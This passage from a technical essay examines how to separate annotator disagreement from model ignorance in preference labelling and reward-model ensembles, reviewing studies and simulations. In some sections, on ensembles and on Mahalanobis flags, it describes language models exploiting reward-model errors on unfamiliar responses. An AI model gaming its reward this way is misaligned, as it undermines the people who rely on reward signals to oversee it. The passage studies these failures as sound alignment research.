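| Prediction of 90% with no votes | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

A developer who ranks these pairs by total entropy sends the even split to people first, although a vote on the other pair would remove about 100 times as much error. The developer then collects labels on a familiar dispute that more labels can't resolve and overlooks a confident prediction based on little evidence.

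An evenly split pair is a good use of labels at first. With a uniform prior, the next vote on it is worth more than a vote on the 90% pair until about seven people have voted. But ranking by total entropy keeps the evenly split pair at the top of the list however many more people vote.

### Learning how far to trust a judge

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Ryan Lail tested whether ranking by model ignorance avoids these errors. Lail works for Composo AI, which evaluates AI outputs and so may have a commercial interest in the method.

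The judge here is a language model that predicts how a pool of people would label an item. Lail represents the belief about the pool's label distribution p as a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two labels:

p ~ Dirichlet(λq̂ + c)

where q̂ is the judge's predicted distribution, c is the count of labels collected so far in each category, and λ is the trust, or the number of labels that the judge's prediction is worth. If the judge predicts 60%, 30% and 10% for three categories, the trust is 5, and five people have given 1, 3 and 1 labels, the parameters are 4, 4.5 and 1.5. The averaged prediction is then 40%, 45% and 15%. The total evidence is 10, half from the judge and half from people.

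A regression sets the trust for each item by predicting log λ from how much the judge's answer changes when the prompt is reworded, the judge's stated confidence, the number of labels the item has, and the item's similarity to labelled items. Its coefficients are the ones that make the collected labels most probable. Both parts of the entropy split then follow from formulas like those for votes on a single pair, without an ensemble or further calls to the judge.

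Lail describes the method as needing only labels already collected, but some items must have more than one. The model gives a single label in category k the probability q̂ₖ whatever the trust is, so single labels reveal nothing about λ. Two labels on the same item both fall in category k with probability

q̂ₖ(λq̂ₖ + 1) / (λ + 1)

which does depend on λ. If labels on the same item agree with each other more often than the judge's predictions imply, the regression learns to trust the judge less. Most preference datasets couldn't support this step.

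### Dice with a known bias

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice. Each die represents a pool of annotators, its bias represents the pool's label distribution, and each roll represents one label. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, received a description of each die and up to ten actual rolls, then predicted the outcome of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to nearly complete.

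Because the biases were known, Lail could compare both estimates with the truth. The true disagreement is the entropy of the die's bias. The true error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's predicted probabilities and the die's actual ones (the Manhattan distance), which ranges from 0 to 2. The table gives rank correlations, with 95% intervals for the two that should be high.

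| Estimate | With true disagreement | With true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 (0.32 to 0.55) | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.70) |

Each estimate tracked the quantity it was meant to measure and not the other. The two true quantities had a correlation of −0.23, so the dice contributed a little to this contrast. As the model received more rolls, its average epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while its average aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near the true average of 0.892.

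The test was favourable in that the regression had how informative each description was as an input. Developers seldom have such a clean signal of how much information a judge has. Total entropy also correlated with the true error at 0.57, not far below the epistemic estimate's 0.66. This judge predicted equal chances when it had no information, so its ignorance produced high entropy.

The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 90.9 for dice with uninformative descriptions and 0.4 when the description said only that the die was weighted, although the judge's error was almost the same in both cases. With the most informative descriptions, the error was close to zero, but confidence averaged only 14.8.

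### Human disagreement in ChaosNLI

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a dataset of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used half of each pair's labels to fit the model and supply new labels, and the other half to measure error. The model started with 0 to 10 labels per pair. Each rule then chose 10% of the pairs (311) to receive more labels.

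The table gives the total error removed, measured by Manhattan distance and summed over the chosen items. The intervals are for the difference between each result and the result of ranking items by the total entropy of the judge's prediction.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed | Difference from total entropy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest mutual information | 15.0 | +6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
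| Fewest labels first | 14.3 | +6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Highest value of one label under squared error | 12.7 | +4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Random | 8.3 | +0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Highest total entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 | |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |
| Highest total entropy after adding the labels | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to 3.3) |

Ranking by mutual information removed 83% more error than ranking by total entropy, which did no better than choosing at random. With a 20% budget, the difference grew to 12.8 (4.3 to 20.4), but it was inconclusive with budgets below 10%. Lail planned to base the main comparison on the value of one label under squared error, and that result was inconclusive too. The mutual information result is therefore exploratory, and mutual information was the best of several rules. The intervals describe only these 3,113 items.

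The more important result is that mutual information beat the fewest-labels rule by only 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1. In the regression, each of the judge's predictions was worth roughly the same amount, about five labels. Total evidence was therefore close to five plus the number of labels, so ranking by mutual information amounted to ranking by label count. The experiment supports sending labels where evidence is scarce, but a developer could do that by counting labels.

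Counting existing labels does little to prioritize most preference data. If a million candidate comparisons have no labels, they all get the same top priority, and only an estimate of how well the model understands each one could rank them. ChaosNLI couldn't test that part of the method because the judge's trustworthiness hardly varied. Lail argues that a proper test needs many labels per item and items that differ in how familiar they are to the judge, and knows of no public dataset with both.

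### When the two rankings should differ

Lail used simulations to explore conditions that ChaosNLI lacked. The main simulation draws 2,000 items from the Dirichlet model itself, so the best possible selection is known. The table shows how much more of that selection's benefit a developer gets by ranking items by epistemic uncertainty instead of total entropy, again with a 10% budget.

| Simulated items | Advantage of epistemic ranking (percentage points) |
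|---|---|
| Equal trust and equal numbers of labels | 0 |
| Equal trust, but 0 to 10 labels | 35 |
| Widely varying trust | 81 |
| Widely varying trust, with contested items tending to be unfamiliar | 50 |
| Widely varying trust, but no useful signal of familiarity | 32 |

When every item has the same evidence, the two rankings select equally good items, so separating the uncertainties gains nothing. The loss from using total entropy comes from uneven evidence, and differences in label counts alone are enough to cause it.

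In the simulation, epistemic ranking kept a large advantage over total entropy even when annotator disagreement and model ignorance had a correlation of 0.8. The advantage was smaller than without the correlation. Total entropy might find the right items anyway when the questions that divide people are also those where model ignorance is greatest.

These figures show what the method can achieve when its assumptions hold, but they don't predict how much it will help on real data. A further simulation broke those assumptions by corrupting the judge's stated confidence. The advantage stayed at about 50 points through moderate corruption, and also when high confidence meant high error, because the regression learned to reverse the signal. It fell to 3.6 points when confidence carried no information and nothing else indicated how the quality of the judge's predictions varied. The real judge came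 close to that condition on ChaosNLI, where its stated confidence correlated at only −0.13 with its error. A moderately good familiarity signal from outside the judge raised the advantage to 23.5 points, so a developer has good reason to look for one.

### Results from active preference learning

In a 2024 active-learning study, Melo and colleagues tested mutual information as a way to choose comparisons for people to label, with and without an added term for prompt diversity. Without the term, it did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries, even with a base model of 140 billion parameters, although it did help on news summaries. Only about 70% of the prompts in its batches were distinct, so some labels were wasted on repeated prompts, in addition to any wasted on comparisons that annotators dispute.

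*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) shows the contrast between simulated and human labels most clearly. Zhou and Biyik trained reward models for simulated robots with 60 selected comparisons per task. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, with errors on 5% to 15% of them. Selecting comparisons by mutual information beat random selection with all five methods used to approximate the posterior, but selecting by total entropy did not beat random selection with either of the two best methods. A defender of the entropy split would expect this result when all the noise is individual error.

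With crowdsourced human labels, no method did better with active than with random selection, and none predicted the labels well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the annotators had several distinct kinds of preference, which their models couldn't represent. If so, these differences in preference removed the benefit of selecting by mutual information. But they didn't test this explanation, and careless labelling could have had the same effect.

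Other recent experiments can't settle the matter because their labels don't come from people. Nabail and colleagues choose comparisons partly by reward uncertainty, but the simulator's true reward decides every label, so there are no disputes to avoid. AI judges supply the labels in two studies of language models:

- **Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback***, tested a rule that picks the two responses whose predicted preference has the widest confidence interval. Reward models trained on these pairs gained 0.297 on the RewardBench 2 test, compared with 0.278 for random pairs, which is within the variation they expect by chance. Chatbots trained on the pairs gained only 0.016 on average, compared with 0.046 for random pairs.
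- **Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat***, selected prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, then pairs by the size of the margin. This gave no consistent advantage over random selection and made each training cycle about 20 times slower, although it did protect one small model from sudden losses of ability.

Neither study used mutual information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also computes its interval from the spread of single scores rather than the spread of the margin. A rule that favoured pairs with a large possible gap in quality did much better, with gains of 0.339 for reward models and 0.120 for chatbots. Pairs with a clear contrast may therefore be more useful for training than the pairs a model is least sure about.

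Other results are positive. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a new form of uncertainty sampling consistently outperformed existing methods on real preference datasets. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that active learning benefits most from the zero-one measure, which for preferences would direct labels to pairs where it is uncertain which response the majority prefers.

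*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain these mixed results. It used images with repeated human labels to calculate how much of a model's error on each image would disappear with better knowledge. Mutual information estimates this quantity. Choosing images for labelling by the true quantity worked about as well as random selection or worse on a group of datasets covering subjects such as plankton and tree species, but better than random on photographs labelled by apparent age. In both cases, choosing by ordinary scores such as total entropy generally worked better.

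Even a perfect measure of ignorance can therefore be a poor guide to what people should label next. A label is valuable if it improves predictions on many other inputs, but a model may be badly wrong about an unusual input whose label would help little elsewhere. Paplhám and colleagues also ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified reducible error and by how well they chose inputs to label. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between about −0.08 and 0.18. The performance of mutual information in active learning is thus weak evidence about whether developers should use it to flag predictions they shouldn't trust.

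Few tests outside image classification use several human labels per item. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used Reddit comments that three to five people had labelled with 28 emotions. Selecting comments by mutual information failed because it upset the balance between common and rare emotions. A choice between two responses doesn't have this problem in the same form.

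For preferences, a direct test would count how many of the selected comparisons annotators disagree on. MultiPref's four labels per pair are too few to do this reliably. Four annotators drawn from an evenly divided pool will all agree one time in eight, and four drawn from a pool divided 80 to 20 will split two to two about 15% of the time.

### Choosing what to do with a flagged comparison

Separation can also matter after a comparison has been flagged. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, the system should defer to a person on ambiguous faces and reject images unlike its training data. A single threshold can't do both, because the two kinds of image fall on the same side of it. A method with only one score identified annotator disagreement about as well as the aleatoric estimate. Having two scores instead helped by letting the system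 respond differently to each kind of image.

When a comparison of chatbot responses is flagged, a developer may need to collect more labels, record the disagreement, or clarify the question. The table shows the result of each choice in three situations.

| Situation | Collect labels | Preserve the disagreement | Clarify the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have judged the pair, but most would agree | Suitable | A chance split becomes a lasting one in the training data | Delay, with little gain |
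| Many people have judged the pair and hold different values | Money spent with almost no change in the estimate | Suitable | New instructions may hide the dispute |
| People understand the prompt in different ways | More labels confirm the split without explaining it | Different readings pass for different values | Suitable |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of an annotated comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, so 50 labels on one disputed pair would cost $5 to $35. If the developer flags pairs by mutual information and sets the threshold at about 50 votes, spending on that pair stops there. With a flag based on total entropy, an evenly split pair would stay flagged no matter how many labels it received. The bigger problem may be that disputes use up the budget and leave other comparisons unlabeled.

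Preserving disagreement before enough people have judged a pair builds an error into the training data. Suppose 95% of the annotator pool prefers A, but only three people have judged the pair. The chance that they don't all agree is about one in seven. If two choose A and one chooses B, a model trained to match that split learns a reward margin of 0.69 instead of the 2.94 that matches the pool. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

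Removing a real dispute has the opposite effect. *Diverging Preferences* warns that a chatbot trained on such rewards may answer from a single user's perspective even when users want different things. Clarifying the annotators' instructions can also cause this. If annotators disagree about length, telling them to prefer shorter answers would produce agreement only by making the choice for them. But when the prompt itself is ambiguous, clarifying it is the right remedy.

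For a related choice, Saravanan and colleagues propose a rule under which the system asks for further input or abstains if too many people have no strict preference. Otherwise, it personalises its behaviour if persistent disagreement exceeds a threshold, and treats the remaining disagreement as noise if it does not. They prove that when two pools produce the same anonymous labels but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only those labels must be wrong at least half the time for one of the pools. Their rule assumes that the developer can estimate how the pool divides, so it can't replace a check for model ignorance.

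This favours first collecting a few labels from different people. If the uncertainty came from model ignorance, the new labels will move the model's prediction towards the pool's. If the split persists, the developer has wasted only a few labels and can ask some annotators again, let them abstain, or ask how they understood the prompt. According to *ResponseRank*, MultiPref also records how strongly each annotator preferred a response and how long they took, which could help identify weak preferences and hurried judgments.

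*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* suggests using its disjoint-head model to choose between adding annotators and preserving disagreement. In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, the rule routed items in the predicted direction. The rule has no separate option for ambiguous prompts, so lasting disagreement caused by unclear wording could still be recorded in the training data as a difference in values.

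## Whether the split can flag options no human has judged

On ChaosNLI, sending annotators the items with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking items by mutual information. Unjudged options all have zero labels, so label counts can't rank them, and both parts of the entropy split must be extrapolated. Mutual information depends on how differently the ensemble members extrapolate, and expected entropy depends on how much annotator disagreement they predict. Members that started from the same pretrained model may extrapolate in the same way, and the disagreement they predict may carry over from familiar options that only look similar. When both happen, an option nobody has judged gets the same values as one that many people have judged and disagreed about.

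### Why ensemble members agree

Developers usually build a preference model on a base model, a language model already trained on a large body of text. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten reward models that share one frozen Gemma model with about two billion parameters. Each member has its own output layer of 2,048 weights, so the members differ in roughly one parameter in a million.

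Such a layer computes a weighted sum of the base model's features for a response. If the training comparisons vary in all 2,048 features independently, and no set of weights predicts every label perfectly, the Bradley-Terry loss has a single minimum. Ensemble members that reach it on the same data have identical weights and agree about every option, including those no human has judged. Stopping the training early or resampling the data leaves some differences between members, but none of these reflects uncertainty about the features.

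Ensemble members that train all their layers can differ more, but they still start from the same pretrained weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that an ordinary ensemble measures only the randomness of the training procedure. A single pretraining run shared by all the members adds nothing to that randomness.

A simple calculation shows what shared errors do to the spread. Suppose each member's error in the reward margin has a mean of zero and variance v across options, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. For M members,

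expected variance among members = (1 − ρ)v

expected squared error of their average = ρv + (1 − ρ)v/M

If ρ is 0.9 and the ensemble has five members, the variance among them is 0.1v but the squared error is 0.92v, about nine times as large. Increasing the ensemble to 50 members only reduces the squared error to 0.902v. For the variance to be a better guide to the error, the members must be less correlated.

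For example, suppose 73% of people would prefer B to A, so that the correct margin for A over B is −1, but every member inherits an error of +3. If the members' margins cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, they predict that 88% of people prefer A. The mutual information is then about 0.007 bits, the same as for a pair on which 100 people have voted.

### Tests of reward-model ensembles

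Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, suspected that a shared base model was a problem after two disappointing results. They fine-tuned every ensemble member from the same language model, varying the initial weights of the final layer and the comparisons used to train each member. They used the variance of the members' predicted probabilities to choose which of the available human comparisons of Reddit summaries to train on. With up to 4,096 labels, this did no better than random selection on Reddit summaries or on news summaries, which were not in the training data.

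To find out why, they trained a reference reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew new labels from those predictions and trained ensembles on them, so they could calculate each ensemble's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. By their calculation, even a correlation of 0.36 explains only about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so the weakness was in the epistemic estimate. The test may even have made that estimate look better than it is, because it didn't count mistakes the ensemble shared with the reference model.

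Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried different base models in *Helping or Herding?*, which Gleave and Irving had not done. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each base model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest models scored 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

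The differences appeared when a reward model chose the best of many responses. Other reward models from the same pretraining run scored its choices much higher than reward models from different runs did. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different runs disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning also increased the disagreement between reward models, especially between those from different runs. A flag based on disagreement can therefore detect some unfamiliar responses, provided that the reward models have different base models.

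Using different runs also improved the choices. Reddit summaries chosen by an ensemble from five runs beat the original language model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same data scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors.

Ensemble members shared some errors even when they were pretrained separately. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses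 but too little of it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They did not calculate mutual information, but like any measure of disagreement, it cannot flag an error that every member makes.

More recently, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a base model can contribute to a reward model's scores. The study covered ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Across 54 prompts, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and the Gemma-based models words about relationships.

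Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the base models' own word probabilities and in reward models they trained with identical data and settings. The difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of data. Where human comparisons don't settle a question, pretraining can apparently determine which answer a reward model prefers. An ensemble built only on Gemma might agree on "Love" even if no annotator had compared the two words, while an ensemble that mixed the two families would be more likely to disagree. This is a prediction, because Christian and colleagues compared scores and did not test uncertainty estimates.

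*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) still uses disagreement among three reward models as a sign that a response is unlike the training data, although all three come from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. It also reports that keeping a language model close to its starting point did not make later training safer when the language model exploited the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses.

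*RewardUQ* tests its reward models under a mild distribution shift, using prompts from a different source than the training data. It does not compare uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar responses, so its results can't show whether uncertainty rises on unfamiliar ones. Starting from an existing reward model helped its frozen ensembles, but it can make every member repeat the same mistakes.

### A new option that resembles a familiar dispute

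Suppose 100 people have each compared two responses to a user who asks a chatbot to speak as a living celebrity. One response plays the role and the other declines, and the votes split evenly. Another user asks the chatbot to speak as the user's father, who died last week, using his old messages, and nobody has judged a response to such a request. If the base model represents both requests as imitation of a real person, the ensemble members all predict an even split for the new request too.

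How much uncertainty the model attaches to this prediction depends on its features. Let the difference between playing the role and declining be a feature vector of length 1, and give every weight in a linear output layer a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each label on an evenly divided pair adds 0.25 to the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the margin, so after 100 labels the variance is 1/(1 + 25), or 0.038. Suppose the new pair also differs in a feature for bereavement, along which no earlier comparison varied. If the base model registers that feature with strength δ,

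Var(margin) = 1/26 + δ²

| Strength of the new feature, δ | Predicted share | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.99 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.014 bits, the pair gets a flag only if δ is above about 0.2. If the prior's variance were 0.04, as it might be with stronger regularisation, mutual information would be only 0.011 bits even at δ = 1, too low for a flag.

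Without a flag, the developer sees what looks like a familiar disagreement backed by about 100 votes. The prediction would be badly wrong if, say, 90% of people would object to the imitation. Even if people would split evenly, as predicted, the developer would be relying on a judgment that nobody had made.

The split can also raise a false alarm by flagging a comparison that involves no new value judgment. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water in Welsh verse, and only one of two responses gives the right temperature. Nobody has compared responses in Welsh verse before, but almost everyone would prefer the correct answer. If four ensemble members predict that 95% of people will choose it and the fifth predicts 20%, mutual information is 0.35 bits, 25 times the threshold. The high value correctly reflects the model's ignorance, which one Welsh speaker could probably resolve. But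 enough flags of this kind would make the request about the dead father easy to miss. Soares had the same worry about a system that asks about wind patterns before it asks about brains.

### Unfamiliar faces and ambiguous faces

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* tested both parts of the entropy split on one ensemble of five networks, which classified the emotions in photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each photograph. The epistemic score tracked annotator disagreement nearly as well as the aleatoric score. The researchers also measured how often the epistemic score was higher for an unfamiliar image than for a familiar one, where 0.5 is chance.

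| Unfamiliar images | Detection by the epistemic score |
|---|---|
| Five types of corruption at the highest severity | 0.699 |
| Faces from another dataset, RAF-DB | 0.538 |
| Images without a face | 0.754 |

The epistemic score responded to obvious changes and mostly missed a subtle one. Averaged over the shift tests, it was hardly better than the aleatoric score (0.599 compared with 0.587). Both scores rose when the researchers corrupted the images.

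The researchers regard the low figure for RAF-DB as desirable because those faces resemble the training images. However, the ensemble's accuracy fell from about 86% on familiar faces to 71% on RAF-DB, so its error rate roughly doubled while the epistemic score changed little. Some of the extra errors may occur because the two datasets define emotions differently.

The study also tested whether the epistemic score could reject corrupted images without rejecting familiar faces that people found ambiguous. At a threshold that rejected 70% of the corrupted images, it also rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces. This was better than using a single model's confidence, which rejected 90.2% of them, but worse than rejecting images at random, which would have rejected 70% of both groups. A preference model with the same fault would be more likely to flag familiar options that people disagree about than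 options no human has judged.

The researchers had fine-tuned every layer of all five networks because the epistemic estimates did not respond to shift when they froze the base and varied only the output layer. This fits the argument about shared bases, although corrupted photographs are an imperfect substitute for new options. Corruption removes information from an image, but a response can be clear and still raise a question nobody has considered.

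### Why calibration does not carry over

Higher-order calibration guarantees only averages over groups of pairs drawn like the calibration data. Let a₀ be the average entropy of the annotator pool's label distributions for familiar pairs with a given prediction, and a₁ the same average for new pairs that receive it. If new pairs make up a share w of the group, the true average is

(1 − w)a₀ + w a₁

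The calibration data determine a₀ but contain no information about a₁.

Suppose the model predicts an even split for a group of familiar pairs, and people are evenly divided on every one. Its estimates of 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty are correct. Reinforcement learning then produces new responses that receive the same prediction, although 95% of people would reject them. If these responses make up 40% of the group, the correct values are 0.71 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.19 bits of epistemic uncertainty, but the model's estimates remain 1 and 0.

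Optimisation can make the error worse because it favours responses whose scores are too high. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new responses helps only if the data contain similar ones. A developer could instead have several people label each response in a new sample and then recalibrate, but this works only after people have judged the kind of option that the flag was supposed to find. Ahdritz and colleagues list detecting inputs unlike the training data as an open question for their method.

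### When people have no settled view

If people considered an option no one has judged, they might agree about it, disagree, or have no settled view. The entropy split can't distinguish these cases in advance because the option has no labels. Labels from different people would show whether they agree, and asking them repeatedly and letting them abstain would separate firm disagreement from the lack of a settled view.

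Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer an explanation of why one person may be undecided. They assume that people judge by several priorities, such as saving as many lives as possible and protecting their family. Let ωⱼ be the weight of priority j and uⱼ(A) how well option A serves it. The evidence for each option is then

s_A = Σⱼ ωⱼ max(uⱼ(A) − uⱼ(B), 0)

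s_B = Σⱼ ωⱼ max(uⱼ(B) − uⱼ(A), 0)

A person is indifferent if there is little evidence on either side, and conflicted if there is strong evidence on both. Flanigan and Si illustrate this with a runaway trolley. Choosing between sparing an old sandwich and a plastic bag produces indifference, while choosing between one's mother and a thousand strangers may produce conflict.

They prove that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which only the difference s_A − s_B matters and nobody is ever undecided. If both sums are 5, or both are 0, the difference is zero and the model predicts 0.5. The two cases call for different treatment, because an indifferent person would accept either response from a chatbot, while a conflicted person might not want the chatbot to choose at all.

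A preference model may fail to predict that people are undecided. This is a gap in what the model has learned, and labels with an abstain option would correct it. After that, only people's decision is missing, and more training can't supply it. Under the definitions used for the split, the remaining uncertainty about forced answers is aleatoric.

A flag based on mutual information can therefore disappear before anyone has reached a view. Suppose 100 undecided people have to choose between playing the dead father and declining, and they choose at random. Mutual information falls to about 0.007 bits, so the flag disappears. If people later think the question through, their answers may change, and the old labels will be out of date.

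Interviews suggest that indecision is common on hard questions. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts in which 20 people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 interviews. In 8 interviews, these signs appeared on at least two of the three choices. Some of the signs, such as hedging and self-correction, may reflect how people think aloud. In simulations with known features, letting simulated people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. That result depends on the simulated people reporting indecision as the model assumes.

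Even a clear answer about one comparison may not settle how a system should behave in general. In another example from Flanigan and Si, a person wants two recipients to get nearly equal shares of two items, with a slight preference for the first recipient. When asked about each item separately, the person favours the first recipient both times. A learner that takes these answers at face value gives that recipient everything, which is almost the worst outcome by the person's standard. Similarly, someone might approve of one imitation of a dead relative but object to a chatbot that always provides such imitations.

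### Flags based on distance or counts

A developer can instead ask how far a new option is from the familiar ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this inside a reward model. If h is the model's internal representation of a response, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representations of ordinary responses, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

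D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. If the representations follow a Gaussian distribution, D² has a known distribution, and the method can flag any response whose D² would be exceeded less than 1% of the time. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model's errors consistently appeared as outliers. The method does not need disagreement between ensemble members, so it can work when they all make the same mistake.

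The ordinary responses in this method are those of the language model before reinforcement learning, and people may never have judged them. A small distance therefore shows that a response is typical of that model, not that humans have considered anything like it. Miao and colleagues also train the representation to discard information that doesn't help predict the preference labels. If bereavement never affected a past comparison, the representation may discard it, and the imitation of the dead father will look like any other role-play.

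The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* comes closer to counting human judgments. Applied to a pair with feature difference d, its variance is

dᵀH⁻¹d, with H = Σᵢ dᵢdᵢᵀ + λI

where dᵢ is the feature difference in the i-th training comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the prior. To save computation, *RewardUQ* leaves out weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. For fixed features, the variance then depends only on which pairs people compared, not on how they voted. If n comparisons have exactly the difference d, with length 1, and the rest are unrelated to it, the variance is 1/(n + λ).

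We can turn this into an effective number of comparisons, |d|²/(dᵀH⁻¹d) − λ, where |d| is the length of d. In the role-play example with λ = 1, it is 100 when δ is 0, about 50 when δ is 0.1, and about 1 when δ is 1. This count avoids the margin effect, and it still flags remote options with a large mean margin, which mutual information can miss. But it depends on the base model's features. If they don't capture the bereavement, the count for the new option is still 100, all from the celebrity dispute.

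A literal count has the opposite fault. Almost every response would have a count of zero, because chatbots rarely write the same response twice. A useful count therefore needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one means deciding which differences matter to people. The count must also leave out labels from AI systems, such as those in UltraFeedback.

Each of these flags can miss a difference that its features leave out, so a developer also needs to check some unflagged comparisons. If people review 300 of them, drawn at random from the current system's output, and find no unconsidered question, then probably fewer than 1% of unflagged comparisons contain one. The developer has to repeat the check as training changes the system's responses.
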